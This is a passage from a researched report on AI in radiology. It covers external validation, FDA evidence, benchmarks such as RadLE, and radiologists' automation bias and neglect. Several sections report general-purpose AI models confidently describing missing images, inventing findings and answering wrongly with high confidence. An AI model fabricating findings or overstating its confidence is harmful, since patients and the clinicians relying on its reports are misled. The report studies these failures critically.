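Now use the model to screen 1,000 women of whom six have breast cancer. It flags about five of the six. It also flags 10% of the 994 healthy women, which is about 99. Only five of the 104 flagged women have cancer, so the positive predictive value has dropped to 5%. The general formula, where prevalence is the share of people with the disease, is:

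Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In this screening example, if sensitivity stayed at 90%, half the alarms would be real only if the model wrongly flagged no more than about five of the 994 healthy women. That requires a specificity of about 99.5%. Raising specificity from 90% to that level means eliminating 19 of every 20 false alarms.

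Zech and colleagues, for example, set the cut-off of their NIH-trained model to catch 95% of pneumonia cases at each site. Pneumonia was rare at the NIH, and 1.5% of the X-rays the model flagged there showed it. At Mount Sinai, the share was 40%, even though the model's specificity was slightly lower.

Radiologists also raise a larger share of false alarms when a condition is rare, but they can have much higher specificity than a program. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* compared a commercial chest X-ray program with radiologists' written reports on a group of patients, 2% of whom had a collapsed lung. Both found 70% of the cases. The program's specificity was 95%, but only 23% of its alarms were correct, compared with 78% of the radiologists'. Raising the program's cut-off to the strictest setting increased the share of correct alarms only to 30% and reduced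 the share of cases it found to 30%.

If nobody checks the software's alarms, healthy patients get unnecessary follow-up tests. This is one reason a good benchmark score, even a fairly measured one, is weak evidence that software could work alone.

### How large the loss is

Two systematic reviews have compared how algorithms perform on their developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. Testing on outside data is called external validation. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) covered 86 algorithms from 83 studies. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on outside data, and 24% did substantially worse, according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*. The other review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, could make the comparison for 77 studies and found an average drop of 6%. Results ranged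 from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss, and 78% of the studies lost 10% or less.

A typical model loses a little accuracy when it moves to a new hospital, and between a fifth and a quarter of models lose a lot. A hospital can't tell in advance which kind it is buying. The real losses may be larger, since developers have little reason to publish an external test that went badly, and Yu and colleagues list publication bias among the limits of their review. In the other review, 44% of studies drew their data from a single hospital, and only 31% had external validation. That 31% was still an improvement on an earlier Korean review, which found external testing in only 6% of studies, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Most radiology AI studies lack proper validation*.

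This research is several years old, and much of it tested models that never became products. Newer evidence on commercial software is more encouraging. Mansuri and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis of FDA-approved tools for detecting lung clots. Sensitivity fell from 91% in internal tests to 89% in external ones, and specificity fell from 94% to 88%.

Mansuri and colleagues found that Aidoc's software was about eight percentage points less sensitive at the 17 facilities than in the company's application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reported a sensitivity of 94.9% on 499 scans. Specificity, however, was higher at the facilities, at 99.1% compared with 94.0% in the application. The software missed more clots but raised far fewer false alarms, as it would with a higher cut-off, so the eight-point drop probably overstates the loss in accuracy. At the accuracy reported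 in the application, about a third of the alarms in these hospitals would have been false, but only 8% were. Mansuri and colleagues couldn't confirm that the hospitals ran the version the FDA had reviewed, and they warn against comparing the two sets of figures directly.

A companion tool, which looks for unexpected clots on scans ordered for other reasons, did less well. Its sensitivity was 73.5%, compared with 89.7% in the FDA application. In 61 patients, radiologists had reported a definite or possible clot that a dedicated scan then confirmed. The software had flagged 42 of those patients.

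Some research models still lose considerable accuracy on outside data. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, from 2025, tested several models that predict whether a breast lump is malignant, and they lost an average of 0.12 AUC on outside data. That is more than the Mount Sinai pneumonia model lost at the NIH seven years earlier. The gap seems smaller for established commercial products than for the early research models, but these studies cover different diseases and use different measures, so they can't show how fast it has been closing.

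### What makers test before clearance

Testing at many hospitals is a precaution against such misleading results from one or two, but the FDA's public summaries of cleared devices often don't show whether the maker took it. Of 130 medical AI devices approved between 2015 and 2020, 72% had no public report of testing at more than one site, according to Stanford HAI's *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*.

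That doesn't mean 72% used a single site, because most of the 130 devices had no reported number of sites. HealthITAnalytics' *FDA Evaluations of Medical AI Devices Show Limitations* reports a number for only 41, of which four (about 10%) used one site and eight used two. For 2024, Mousa gives a much higher share, with 38% of models tested at a single hospital among those with a reported number of sites. This is hard to reconcile with the 10%, or with *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and finds a median of four sites. But only 18.4% of those 691 had their sites reported, and when so few makers report, the percentages can vary widely depending on which ones do.

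Reporting has improved. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to read the summaries of 1,227 devices. The share mentioning tests at several sites rose from about 20% to over 50% by 2025. But the share with a prospective evaluation, in which researchers plan the study before collecting the cases, stayed at around 10%.

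Prospective tests matter because a developer working with old scans can choose which ones to include. *FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) found that 5% of 717 radiology devices had been tested prospectively. Only 8% had been tested with a human operator, although most such software is meant for use by one. Tests of whether patients end up healthier are even rarer, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026).

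The FDA summaries may omit tests that makers carried out, so missing evidence doesn't show that a product fails. *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* cites an analysis of commercial radiology AI in which only 30% of individual studies used data from several centres, but most products had multi-site evidence when all their studies were combined. A hospital may still have little evidence about whether a product will work on its own scanners.

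### Whether broader data would close the gap

Someone who expects AI to replace radiologists can reply that these are engineering problems. Developers could train on scans from hundreds of hospitals, include blurry and borderline ones, and balance the disease rates so that shortcuts no longer improve a model's accuracy.

The pneumonia experiments support this reply more than people who cite them usually admit. When disease rates were equal at both sources, the drop in Indiana almost disappeared. Although its score of 0.931 was inflated, the model trained on all the X-rays from both sources also got the best result of any model in Indiana (0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725). Indiana had so few pneumonia cases, though, that the difference could be due to chance.

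Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI Adaptation*, tried a different remedy, retraining a model for each new hospital. They built models to detect collapsed lungs at three American hospital sites. The model trained on NIH images had an AUC of only 0.645 at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston. After further training on 5,000 of Beth Israel's own X-rays, it reached 0.883, about as good as a model trained there from scratch. Across all six pairings of original and new site, retraining raised the AUC at the new site by an average of 0.075.

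Retraining also made the models worse on images from their original hospitals, by an average of 0.176. The retrained NIH model, for example, fell from 0.835 to 0.691 on NIH images. Wu and colleagues conclude that a single model may struggle to work well everywhere. Their experiment is a weak test of that, however, because they retrained on the new hospital's images alone, and mixing in some of the old ones might have prevented much of the decline. The experiment does show that improving a model for one hospital can make it worse at another, so a company that updates its product has to test it again at the sites where it already worked.

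Of the 416 devices that Wu and colleagues examined, 101 had been updated, mostly with new functions, and makers reported retraining only six on new data. American rules froze a model once the FDA had cleared it, and its maker generally had to apply again to change it. Makers can now get a plan for future changes approved in advance. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 had such a plan.

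Training on data from more hospitals won't fix the labels. If radiologists disagree about which X-rays show pneumonia, a model trained on a million more X-rays labeled from their reports will mostly learn to reproduce the disagreement. Better labels require a CT scan, a tissue sample or months of follow-up, all of which cost far more than searching old reports. Broader data also doesn't change how rare a disease is, so it helps with false alarms only if it raises specificity. Aidoc's tool achieved a specificity of 99.1%, which shows that very high specificity is possible for at least some tasks.

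The engineering reply is therefore mostly right about shortcuts and scanners, but too optimistic about how easy the other problems would be to fix. While the gap between accuracy on test images and accuracy in hospitals lasts, it also counts against Hinton's forecast about capability, not just the forecasts about deployment and jobs, because a model that works only on scans like the ones it was trained on can't yet read scans as well as a radiologist.

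Hospitals can protect themselves by testing the software on their own scans before relying on it, but many don't. In 2022 survey data, 26% of hospitals using FDA-cleared imaging AI had tested all their tools on images from their own patients, 18% had tested some, 21% had tested none and 24% weren't sure, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025).

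## How much of image reading AI can do

Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. On 18 September 2026, less than six weeks before the ten years ran out, *Science* published the strongest evidence so far that software can match radiologists at finding abnormalities across a whole region of the body. For that region, his forecast of what software could do was roughly right, at the late end of its range, though the best radiologists in the test still did slightly better than the software. For most other scans the evidence is much weaker, and software that drafts whole reports still does worse than radiologists.

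### One model for the abdomen

Alibaba's research arm, DAMO Academy, developed RADAR with a university hospital in Zhejiang, China. The system looks for 146 findings in 18 organs and other structures on contrast-enhanced abdominal CT scans. In the main comparison, RADAR and 26 radiologists from 14 institutions read the scans of 300 patients. RADAR did better on average than 23 of the radiologists, including all 15 junior ones, according to the Shanghai news site 澎湃新闻, in *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026). The other three, all senior, did slightly better than RADAR. In practice, radiologists also use the patient's symptoms, history and blood results, so the comparison may overstate how well RADAR performs relative to them.

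RADAR lost little accuracy at other hospitals. The technology outlet 新智元 reports an average AUC of 0.913 (1 is perfect) on 39,160 examinations from the developers' own setting and about 0.895 at eight outside centres (*Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了*, 2026). On 27,267 emergency scans, the average was 0.904 for 17 urgent conditions. These are good scores for a system that covers 146 findings, but most of those findings are probably rare, so a cut-off low enough to catch nearly all of them would produce many false alarms.

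Most earlier software learned from images on which doctors had marked the disease by hand. *RADAR* describes a system of the same name that learned from more than 400,000 scans and the reports doctors had already written about them. It first divides a scan into organs, then matches each organ with the sentences about it. To check for a gallstone, for example, it would compare the image of the gallbladder with a phrase describing a gallstone and a phrase ruling one out, and score which fits better. Earlier attempts matched the whole abdomen with the whole report, which made small abnormalities easy to miss among the normal tissue. RADAR outputs scores and a heat map showing where to look, but a doctor still has to write the report.

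Models that cover many diseases may also be somewhat less accurate. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Super-Generalist* that such models do worse on CT than methods that add specialist knowledge. DAMO itself recommends its single-disease models where accuracy on one cancer matters most.

### One product, one question

RADAR is unusual because most radiology products on sale perform one task on one kind of image. Developers built them one disease at a time, and for each disease a team has to collect cases, have doctors mark them, train a model and test it. DAMO did this for cancers of the pancreas, stomach, bowel and oesophagus, and says each model took two to three years. One of its researchers, Jianpeng Zhang, wondered whether they could finish the list of diseases in a lifetime. At two years each, one team would need 292 years to cover 146 findings.

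Developers started with the findings that had the most data or the most obvious market, which left large gaps. Abdomen-pelvis CT is the most common kind of CT in the United States, with more than 20 million examinations a year. In November 2025, nine years after Hinton's forecast, the start-up a2z Radiology AI got clearance for software that flags seven urgent conditions on these scans. Its chief executive said that five of the seven had never had AI triage on the American market. The seven are standard emergencies, including a blocked bowel, an inflamed gallbladder and pancreatitis (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*, 2025). In research too, most of the newer, broader models still handle only one type of image, overwhelmingly the chest X-ray, according to Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*.

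A hospital could try to close the gaps by buying dozens of products, but their false alarms would add up. Suppose it runs 50 tools on every scan, each with a specificity of 99%, and their errors are independent. About 39% of healthy patients would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^50). If each tool had a specificity of 95%, the share would be 92%. Real errors overlap somewhat, which would lower these figures, but a radiologist would still spend much of the day dismissing false alarms.

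Negative results for fifty conditions also don't show that a scan is normal, since the patient may have a condition the software doesn't check for. A report also has to interpret the findings. For the 60-year-old with a cough, a nodule detector might mark an 8 mm spot in the lung. If a scan from four years ago shows the same spot at the same size, it is probably harmless. If the spot is new, the lymph nodes are swollen and the patient is losing weight, the report should raise the possibility of cancer and recommend what to do next. Mall and colleagues, whose company Harrison.ai sells software that detects fixed lists of findings, write that such products help with only one of the mental steps in producing a report. The others include comparing earlier scans, taking account of the patient's history and weighing the possible diagnoses.

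### Broader products

a2z has since added to its seven findings. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a second device for ten more, among them appendicitis, kidney injury and stones in the ureter, as reported by Hall (2026), in *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Software for 10 Findings on Abdominopelvic CT*. A third device, cleared in November, covers nine, from a collapsed lung at the top of the scan to a fractured pelvis at the bottom. The company's co-founder Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the CheXNet study, argues that software shouldn't stop at one finding because doctors don't read scans that way.

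The total of 26 findings slightly overstates the coverage, since a swollen kidney and an aortic aneurysm each appear in two of the devices. Each finding has its own definition and performance tests, according to Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology Receives FDA Approval of a2z-Omni-Triage* (2026). The newest device flags aortic aneurysms only if they measure at least 5 cm, and fluid around the lungs only if the amount is moderate or large. These thresholds suit triage, which aims to find the patients who can't wait, but a radiologist's report would also have to mention a 4 cm aneurysm. All three devices only reorder the queue, and doctors still have to view the full images.

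Some newer products are built on foundation models, large models that learn general patterns from a great many images, and often from reports, before developers adapt them to particular tasks. A company with a good foundation model needs fewer new examples for each additional finding. DeepHealth's chest X-ray software, cleared in September 2026, is reportedly one of the first chest X-ray products of this kind (Hall 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). It marks lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities. Aidoc, whose clot detector the previous section discussed, also has a cleared triage device for body CT scans that is built on a foundation model.

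The next step for AI is drafting the report. In June 2026, Aidoc announced that the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to First Read, its software that writes preliminary text for chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026). That status can speed up the FDA's review but does not allow Aidoc to sell the software.

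The best direct comparison of AI-drafted reports with radiologists' reports comes from a 2025 challenge run by the hospital group Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology. In 2,840 ratings across 117 cases, 113 participants judged reports by Harrison.Rad 1, an earlier Harrison.ai model, clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports. The model therefore trailed radiologists by about 14 percentage points, much less than the 35 points by which it fell short of a perfect score. Harrison.ai's current model reads plain X-rays and mammograms but not CT or MRI, and no regulator has cleared it for clinical use.

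### Radiology's Last Exam

General-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Gemini can attempt any image, so they avoid the problem of narrow coverage. The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India tests them on difficult scans with a benchmark called Radiology's Last Exam, or RadLE. The second version, from July 2026, gave 16 models and a panel of radiologists 200 cases. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

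Those points depend on confidence as well as accuracy. The reader gives a diagnosis and rates its confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. With 2,000 points for 200 cases, full points must be ten per case. Suppose two readers each diagnose 120 cases correctly. One answers every case at full confidence and scores 1,200 minus 800, or 400. The other answers "I don't know" to 60 of the 80 cases it would have got wrong and the rest at full confidence, so it scores 1,200 minus 200, or 1,000. A hospital could rely far more on the second reader's answers.

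By accuracy alone, the best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, nearly equalled the radiologists. Most of the radiologists' lead therefore seems to come from knowing when they might be wrong. This matters for replacing them because a hospital can let a model handle the cases where its confidence is high and send the rest to a doctor, much as ChestLink does with normal chest X-rays, only if that confidence is a good guide to accuracy. Otherwise, a doctor has to check every case. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing over cases. Models with downloadable weights and models built for medicine did badly at this because they attempted almost every case and were often confidently wrong.

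The first version, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025), was smaller and scored only accuracy. It used 50 X-ray, CT and MRI cases, each with a single clear diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models gave one diagnosis per case. Graders who did not know whose answer they were marking gave one point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer. Two months after the September 2025 results, the lab tested the newly released Gemini 3 Pro on the same cases and published its score in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

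| Reader | Score on RadLE version 1 |
|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 51% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% |
| Grok-4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

Gemini 3 Pro averaged 57% over three further runs through Google's API. It recognised a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a bowel folded into itself.

General models' rise from 30% to 51% on identical cases is better evidence of progress than their apparent rise from 30% to near-parity with radiologists in ten months. Gemini 3 Pro was 26 to 32 points behind the radiologists on the first version and nearly level on the second. Unless Google changed the model in between, that difference comes from the new cases or the new panel.

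Datta and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases for RadLE and call the test "spectrum-biased". Most scans in daily work are normal or show something common, so a poor RadLE score could understate how useful a model would be. In other ways the test is easier than the job, because someone has already picked an image that contains the answer, whereas a radiologist has to search hundreds of slices and may find several problems or none.

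Ordinary scans were not much easier for GPT-5. Researchers at Sheba Medical Center in Israel gave it 230 CT, ultrasound and X-ray examinations, and it identified the disease in 40%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Doubts cast on clinical readiness of ChatGPT-5*. It was more accurate overall than GPT-4V, an older model, but less accurate on CT, and it invented at least one finding in 60% of the examinations, up from 46.8% for GPT-4V. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and is no longer a leading model, so these figures are a poor guide to what the best models do now.

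Specialised training seems to help, at least on X-rays. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), Harrison.ai simulated part of the exam that radiologists take to qualify in Britain, using 70 exam sheets. Its own model was the only one to reach the pass standard, and none of the general-purpose models passed a single sheet. But Harrison.ai set the pass marks well above those its human experts suggested, and another language model marked the answers.

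### Diagnoses from images that were never there

In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about images without supplying any. On average, the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind often used in AI testing, most did so 90% to 100% of the time. News coverage in 2026 made this sound like a scandal in hospital software, although the study tested general-purpose models. One article, *Hospital CEO Says He Would Replace Radiologists with AI Right Now*, described AI tools inventing findings on X-rays "they never actually analyzed".

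A doctor would rarely ask about an X-ray without attaching one, but an upload can fail, and nobody may notice because the answer reads like one based on a real image. When the researchers repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose missing images, it named diseases more often than it called the image normal or gave no diagnosis. Some of those diseases, such as heart attacks and melanoma, would require urgent treatment.

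The more important result for judging capability is that models can answer many benchmark questions about images without seeing the images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six standard tests of image understanding, with and without the images. The models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without them, and the problem was among the worst on medical tests. The researchers then trained a small text-only language model on the text of a large set of chest X-ray questions. On new questions from the same set, it beat every leading model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned which answers tend to go with which wording, much as the pneumonia detectors at Mount Sinai had learned which hospital an X-ray came from.

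None of this proves that a model ignores an image when it has one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) tests for this by asking each question with and without the image and comparing the answers. Another follow-up, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), sorted systems into those whose answers depended on the X-ray, those whose answers did not and those that were inconsistent. Three radiologists were more accurate than all the systems on a balanced set of questions.

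High scores on public question-and-answer tests are therefore poor evidence that a model can read scans. The first version of RadLE is much less exposed to this problem because the lab keeps the cases private and used the same written prompt for all 50, so a model that didn't use the image could not have told one case from another.

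## What happens when radiologists read with AI

Most radiology software on sale advises a radiologist, so its value depends on how well the two perform together. An accurate program and an accurate doctor may do no better together than one of them would alone. In a hypothetical example from Langlotz, the software finds 95 of 100 nodules and the radiologist finds 90. If the radiologist also misses the five that the software misses, perhaps because they are faint, the pair can find at most 95, the same as the software alone. If the radiologist also dismisses two of the software's correct marks as false alarms, the pair finds only 93.

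Giving a machine's advice too little weight is called automation neglect. The opposite mistake, automation bias, is giving it too much weight. For example, a radiologist who searches less carefully where the software has marked nothing can miss nodules they would have found unaided.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives mathematical conditions under which a person and a model together beat either one alone. These depend on how much their errors overlap as well as how accurate each is. The conditions are strict, and current models didn't naturally meet them on a range of forecasting questions. The tests did not include medical images.

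### Computer-aided detection in mammography

American radiologists adopted software of this kind, computer-aided detection (CAD), for breast screening more than 20 years ago. The FDA approved it in 1998, but by 2001 radiologists were using it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payment for CAD in response to a shortage of radiologists trained in mammography, which paid badly (*Artificial Intelligence for the Future Radiology Diagnostic Service*). By 2008 they were using CAD on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*).

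The early evidence came mostly from selected sets of mammograms. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes one such test, in which 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without the software. With CAD, they identified 42.1% of the cancers, up from 32.2%, but they also wanted to recall 23.9% of the healthy women for more tests, up from 16.9%. All 19 recalled more women with CAD, so they may have found some of the extra cancers simply by recalling women more readily.

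In 2007 a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, published results from 43 screening facilities in three states. The biopsy rate rose by 19.7% at facilities that introduced CAD, but their cancer detection rate barely changed. The study "sparked a firestorm of debate", according to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Another researcher, Gromet, later reported that CAD raised a single reader's sensitivity with only a small increase in recalls. Few of Fenton's 43 facilities had adopted CAD, and they had not used it for long, but a follow-up study in 2011 again found more recalls and no gain in sensitivity, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

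Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. They used cancer registries to identify the women diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all radiologists | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all radiologists | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women screened | 4.1 | 4.1 |
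| Sensitivity, 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

The last row suggests that CAD made the same radiologists worse, though Lehman and colleagues urge caution because the result comes from a subgroup. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit. They attribute it to false marks. Even if CAD revealed one extra cancer per 1,000 women, which they call the most optimistic view, it would also put 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on those women's images. The radiologist would have to reject all of these and still act on the mark showing the extra cancer.

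CAD looked more useful as a replacement for a second radiologist. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) describes a trial of 31,057 women that tested whether one reader with CAD could match two readers without it. Obermeyer and Emanuel took a 2008 trial as evidence that it could. But in Britain, replacing the second reader with CAD would have cost an extra £227 to £590 per 1,000 women, depending on the size of the screening unit. Equipment, training and follow-up tests cost more than the saved reading time was worth, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*.

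Lehman and colleagues put the cost of CAD to Americans at more than $400 million a year by 2015. In a commentary reported by MDedge, Fenton called on Congress to end Medicare coverage of it. From January 2017, clinics could still use CAD but no longer earned a separate fee for it, because new billing codes combined it with the mammogram, as the insurer EmblemHealth (2016) told doctors. Some accounts date the change to 2018, when Medicare replaced its own mammography codes.

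Use of CAD rose from under 5% to 74% of Medicare screening in seven years, despite little evidence that it helped patients. This makes it harder to blame slow adoption of AI on cautious doctors. CAD is less useful for judging the accuracy of today's software, which raises far fewer false alarms and has done better in a large Swedish screening trial, discussed later.

### Cancers the software did not mark

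An experiment in Britain suggests how CAD could make readers perform worse. Alberdi, a researcher at City University London, and his colleagues wanted to know how often people err when the software errs. They assembled mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer, and deliberately included 20 cancers that CAD had missed, either by marking nothing or by marking only the wrong place. Twenty experienced readers used the films and the CAD output to decide which women to recall.

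Readers using computer-aided detection (CAD) found only 52% of the cancers, far fewer than the researchers expected. To check whether these cancers were simply hard to see, the team gave the same films to 19 other readers without CAD. The second group found significantly more cancers, and the difference was largest for those the software had failed to mark (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*).

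The researchers did not randomly assign readers to the groups, so the first group may have been weaker. That seems unlikely to explain the whole result, since 12 of its 20 members were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 in the second group. The test exaggerated the danger by including so many software failures. The same readers had earlier worked with sets in which CAD missed about 30% of cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds.

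A later study found the same pattern but a smaller effect. For visible masses that CAD had marked, radiologists' sensitivity was about 83% with or without CAD. For unmarked masses, sensitivity fell from 37.4% without CAD to 30.1% with it, Patient Care reports.

Newer experiments have tested the effect of wrong advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Good advice raised the first figure in each pair, so the gaps overstate the harm wrong advice does compared with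 reading unaided. Even so, long experience gave only partial protection. The problem may not be specific to AI, because in another experiment the paper summarises, doctors did worse with inaccurate advice whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

The most careful test of how radiologists use AI advice reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that they give it too little weight. Four economists and computer scientists, including Rajpurkar, recruited 227 radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. The radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. For each finding, they estimated the probability that it was present and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up.

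In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists either the X-ray alone or the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, or both. Most participants read different patients' X-rays under each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats, and 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The last two groups show how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changes. The researchers used the average judgment of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai as the correct answer.

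The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions, but on average their accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI was not given, reduced their errors by 4%, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. An ideal combination of a radiologist's reading and the AI's would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

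The flat average hides gains and losses. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a finding was absent, and worse when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how people revise their beliefs:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × (log strength of the AI's evidence) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined independent evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's output and their own assessment. Radiologists gave an estimated weight of 0.26 to the AI's output and 0.88 to their own assessment. This underweighting of the AI is called automation neglect. If a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of disease, and the AI gives an output that is four times as likely when the disease is present as when it is absent, the correct new estimate is 50%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would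 reach only about 30%.

Underweighting good advice wastes some of its value, but it can't make a radiologist do worse than they would with no advice. The losses come from a second mistake, which is treating the AI as an independent opinion when it has analyzed the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray makes a radiologist 60% sure that a patient has it, while the AI estimates 30%. If the AI's estimate were independent, it would be evidence for the disease because it is well above 10%. But it is based on the same shadow and is lower than the radiologist's estimate, so it may well be a reason for doubt. A radiologist who treats it as independent becomes more confident when they should become less so. In about 22% of readings, the AI's prediction would move the radiologist's estimate in opposite directions depending on whether it was treated as independent.

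Theory supports this explanation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that extra information never harms a perfectly rational decision-maker, but can harm one who ignores the overlap between two sources. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports a separate experiment that also found automation neglect. People held on to their first estimates even though the AI was often more accurate.

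Automation bias and automation neglect can therefore both occur among radiologists, and even in the same person. A radiologist may give too little weight to a confident, correct prediction and still be misled by a vague one or by the absence of a mark. Telling radiologists to trust AI more, or less, would fix one problem but worsen the other.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and having radiologists read most of the rest, usually without seeing its prediction. The best split depends on the cost of a missed diagnosis. If a miss costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. If misses are very expensive, radiologists should be involved in about 51% of cases. Compared with having a radiologist read every case, the most accurate split would reduce errors and save about $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs.

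These savings are probably too optimistic for a real department. The calculation covers one finding at a time, but an X-ray may be clearly free of one abnormality and uncertain for another, so a radiologist would have to open it anyway. The AI was also an academic model from 2019. The radiologists had seen 50 examples of its output but had not spent months using it and learning where it fails, though about 48% of them did improve with it. The recommendation also assumes that the law allows a hospital to let software decide a case.

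### Clot detection at one hospital system

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied radiologists who did have years to get used to their software. Between August 2019 and July 2022, an American academic health system equipped eight sites with a tool for detecting clots in the lung arteries. The study covers 117,063 scans read by 389 radiologists from 2012 to 2024, before and after the tool arrived.

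Radiologists agreed with the software 97% of the time when it found no clot and 84% of the time when it flagged one. They rejected about 30% of its positive findings in the first year, but about 12% by the second. Perhaps they learned that the software was usually right, or they stopped checking so carefully. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because it has no independent record of who had a clot.

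Among patients who were scanned again within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the software's flag, the radiologist and the software both found no clot on the repeat scan in 65% of cases and both found one in 31%. Most of the rejections may therefore have been right, but few patients had a repeat scan, and a new clot can form within a month.

Radiologists never settled on a common way of using the tool. By the fifth year, the typical radiologist rejected almost none of the tool's positive findings, while the most sceptical 5% rejected around half or more. Rejection rates did not clearly vary with years of experience.

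The average number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month. The average time from order to diagnosis barely changed (3.57 hours before, 3.72 after), and death rates stayed about the same. There are several reasons not to conclude that AI doubled radiologists' output.

The roughly 3.6 hours starts when a doctor orders the scan, so it includes waiting for the scanner and in the queue as well as reading time. The monthly volumes per radiologist cover only scans for suspected clots, a small part of most radiologists' work. They could double if a hospital assigned the same scans to fewer people, and the number of radiologists reading them did fall from 309 in the earlier period to 187 in the later one, though some of that difference is because the earlier period was longer. Total scan volume was also growing well before the software arrived, from about 300 a month in 2013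 to 900 in 2020.

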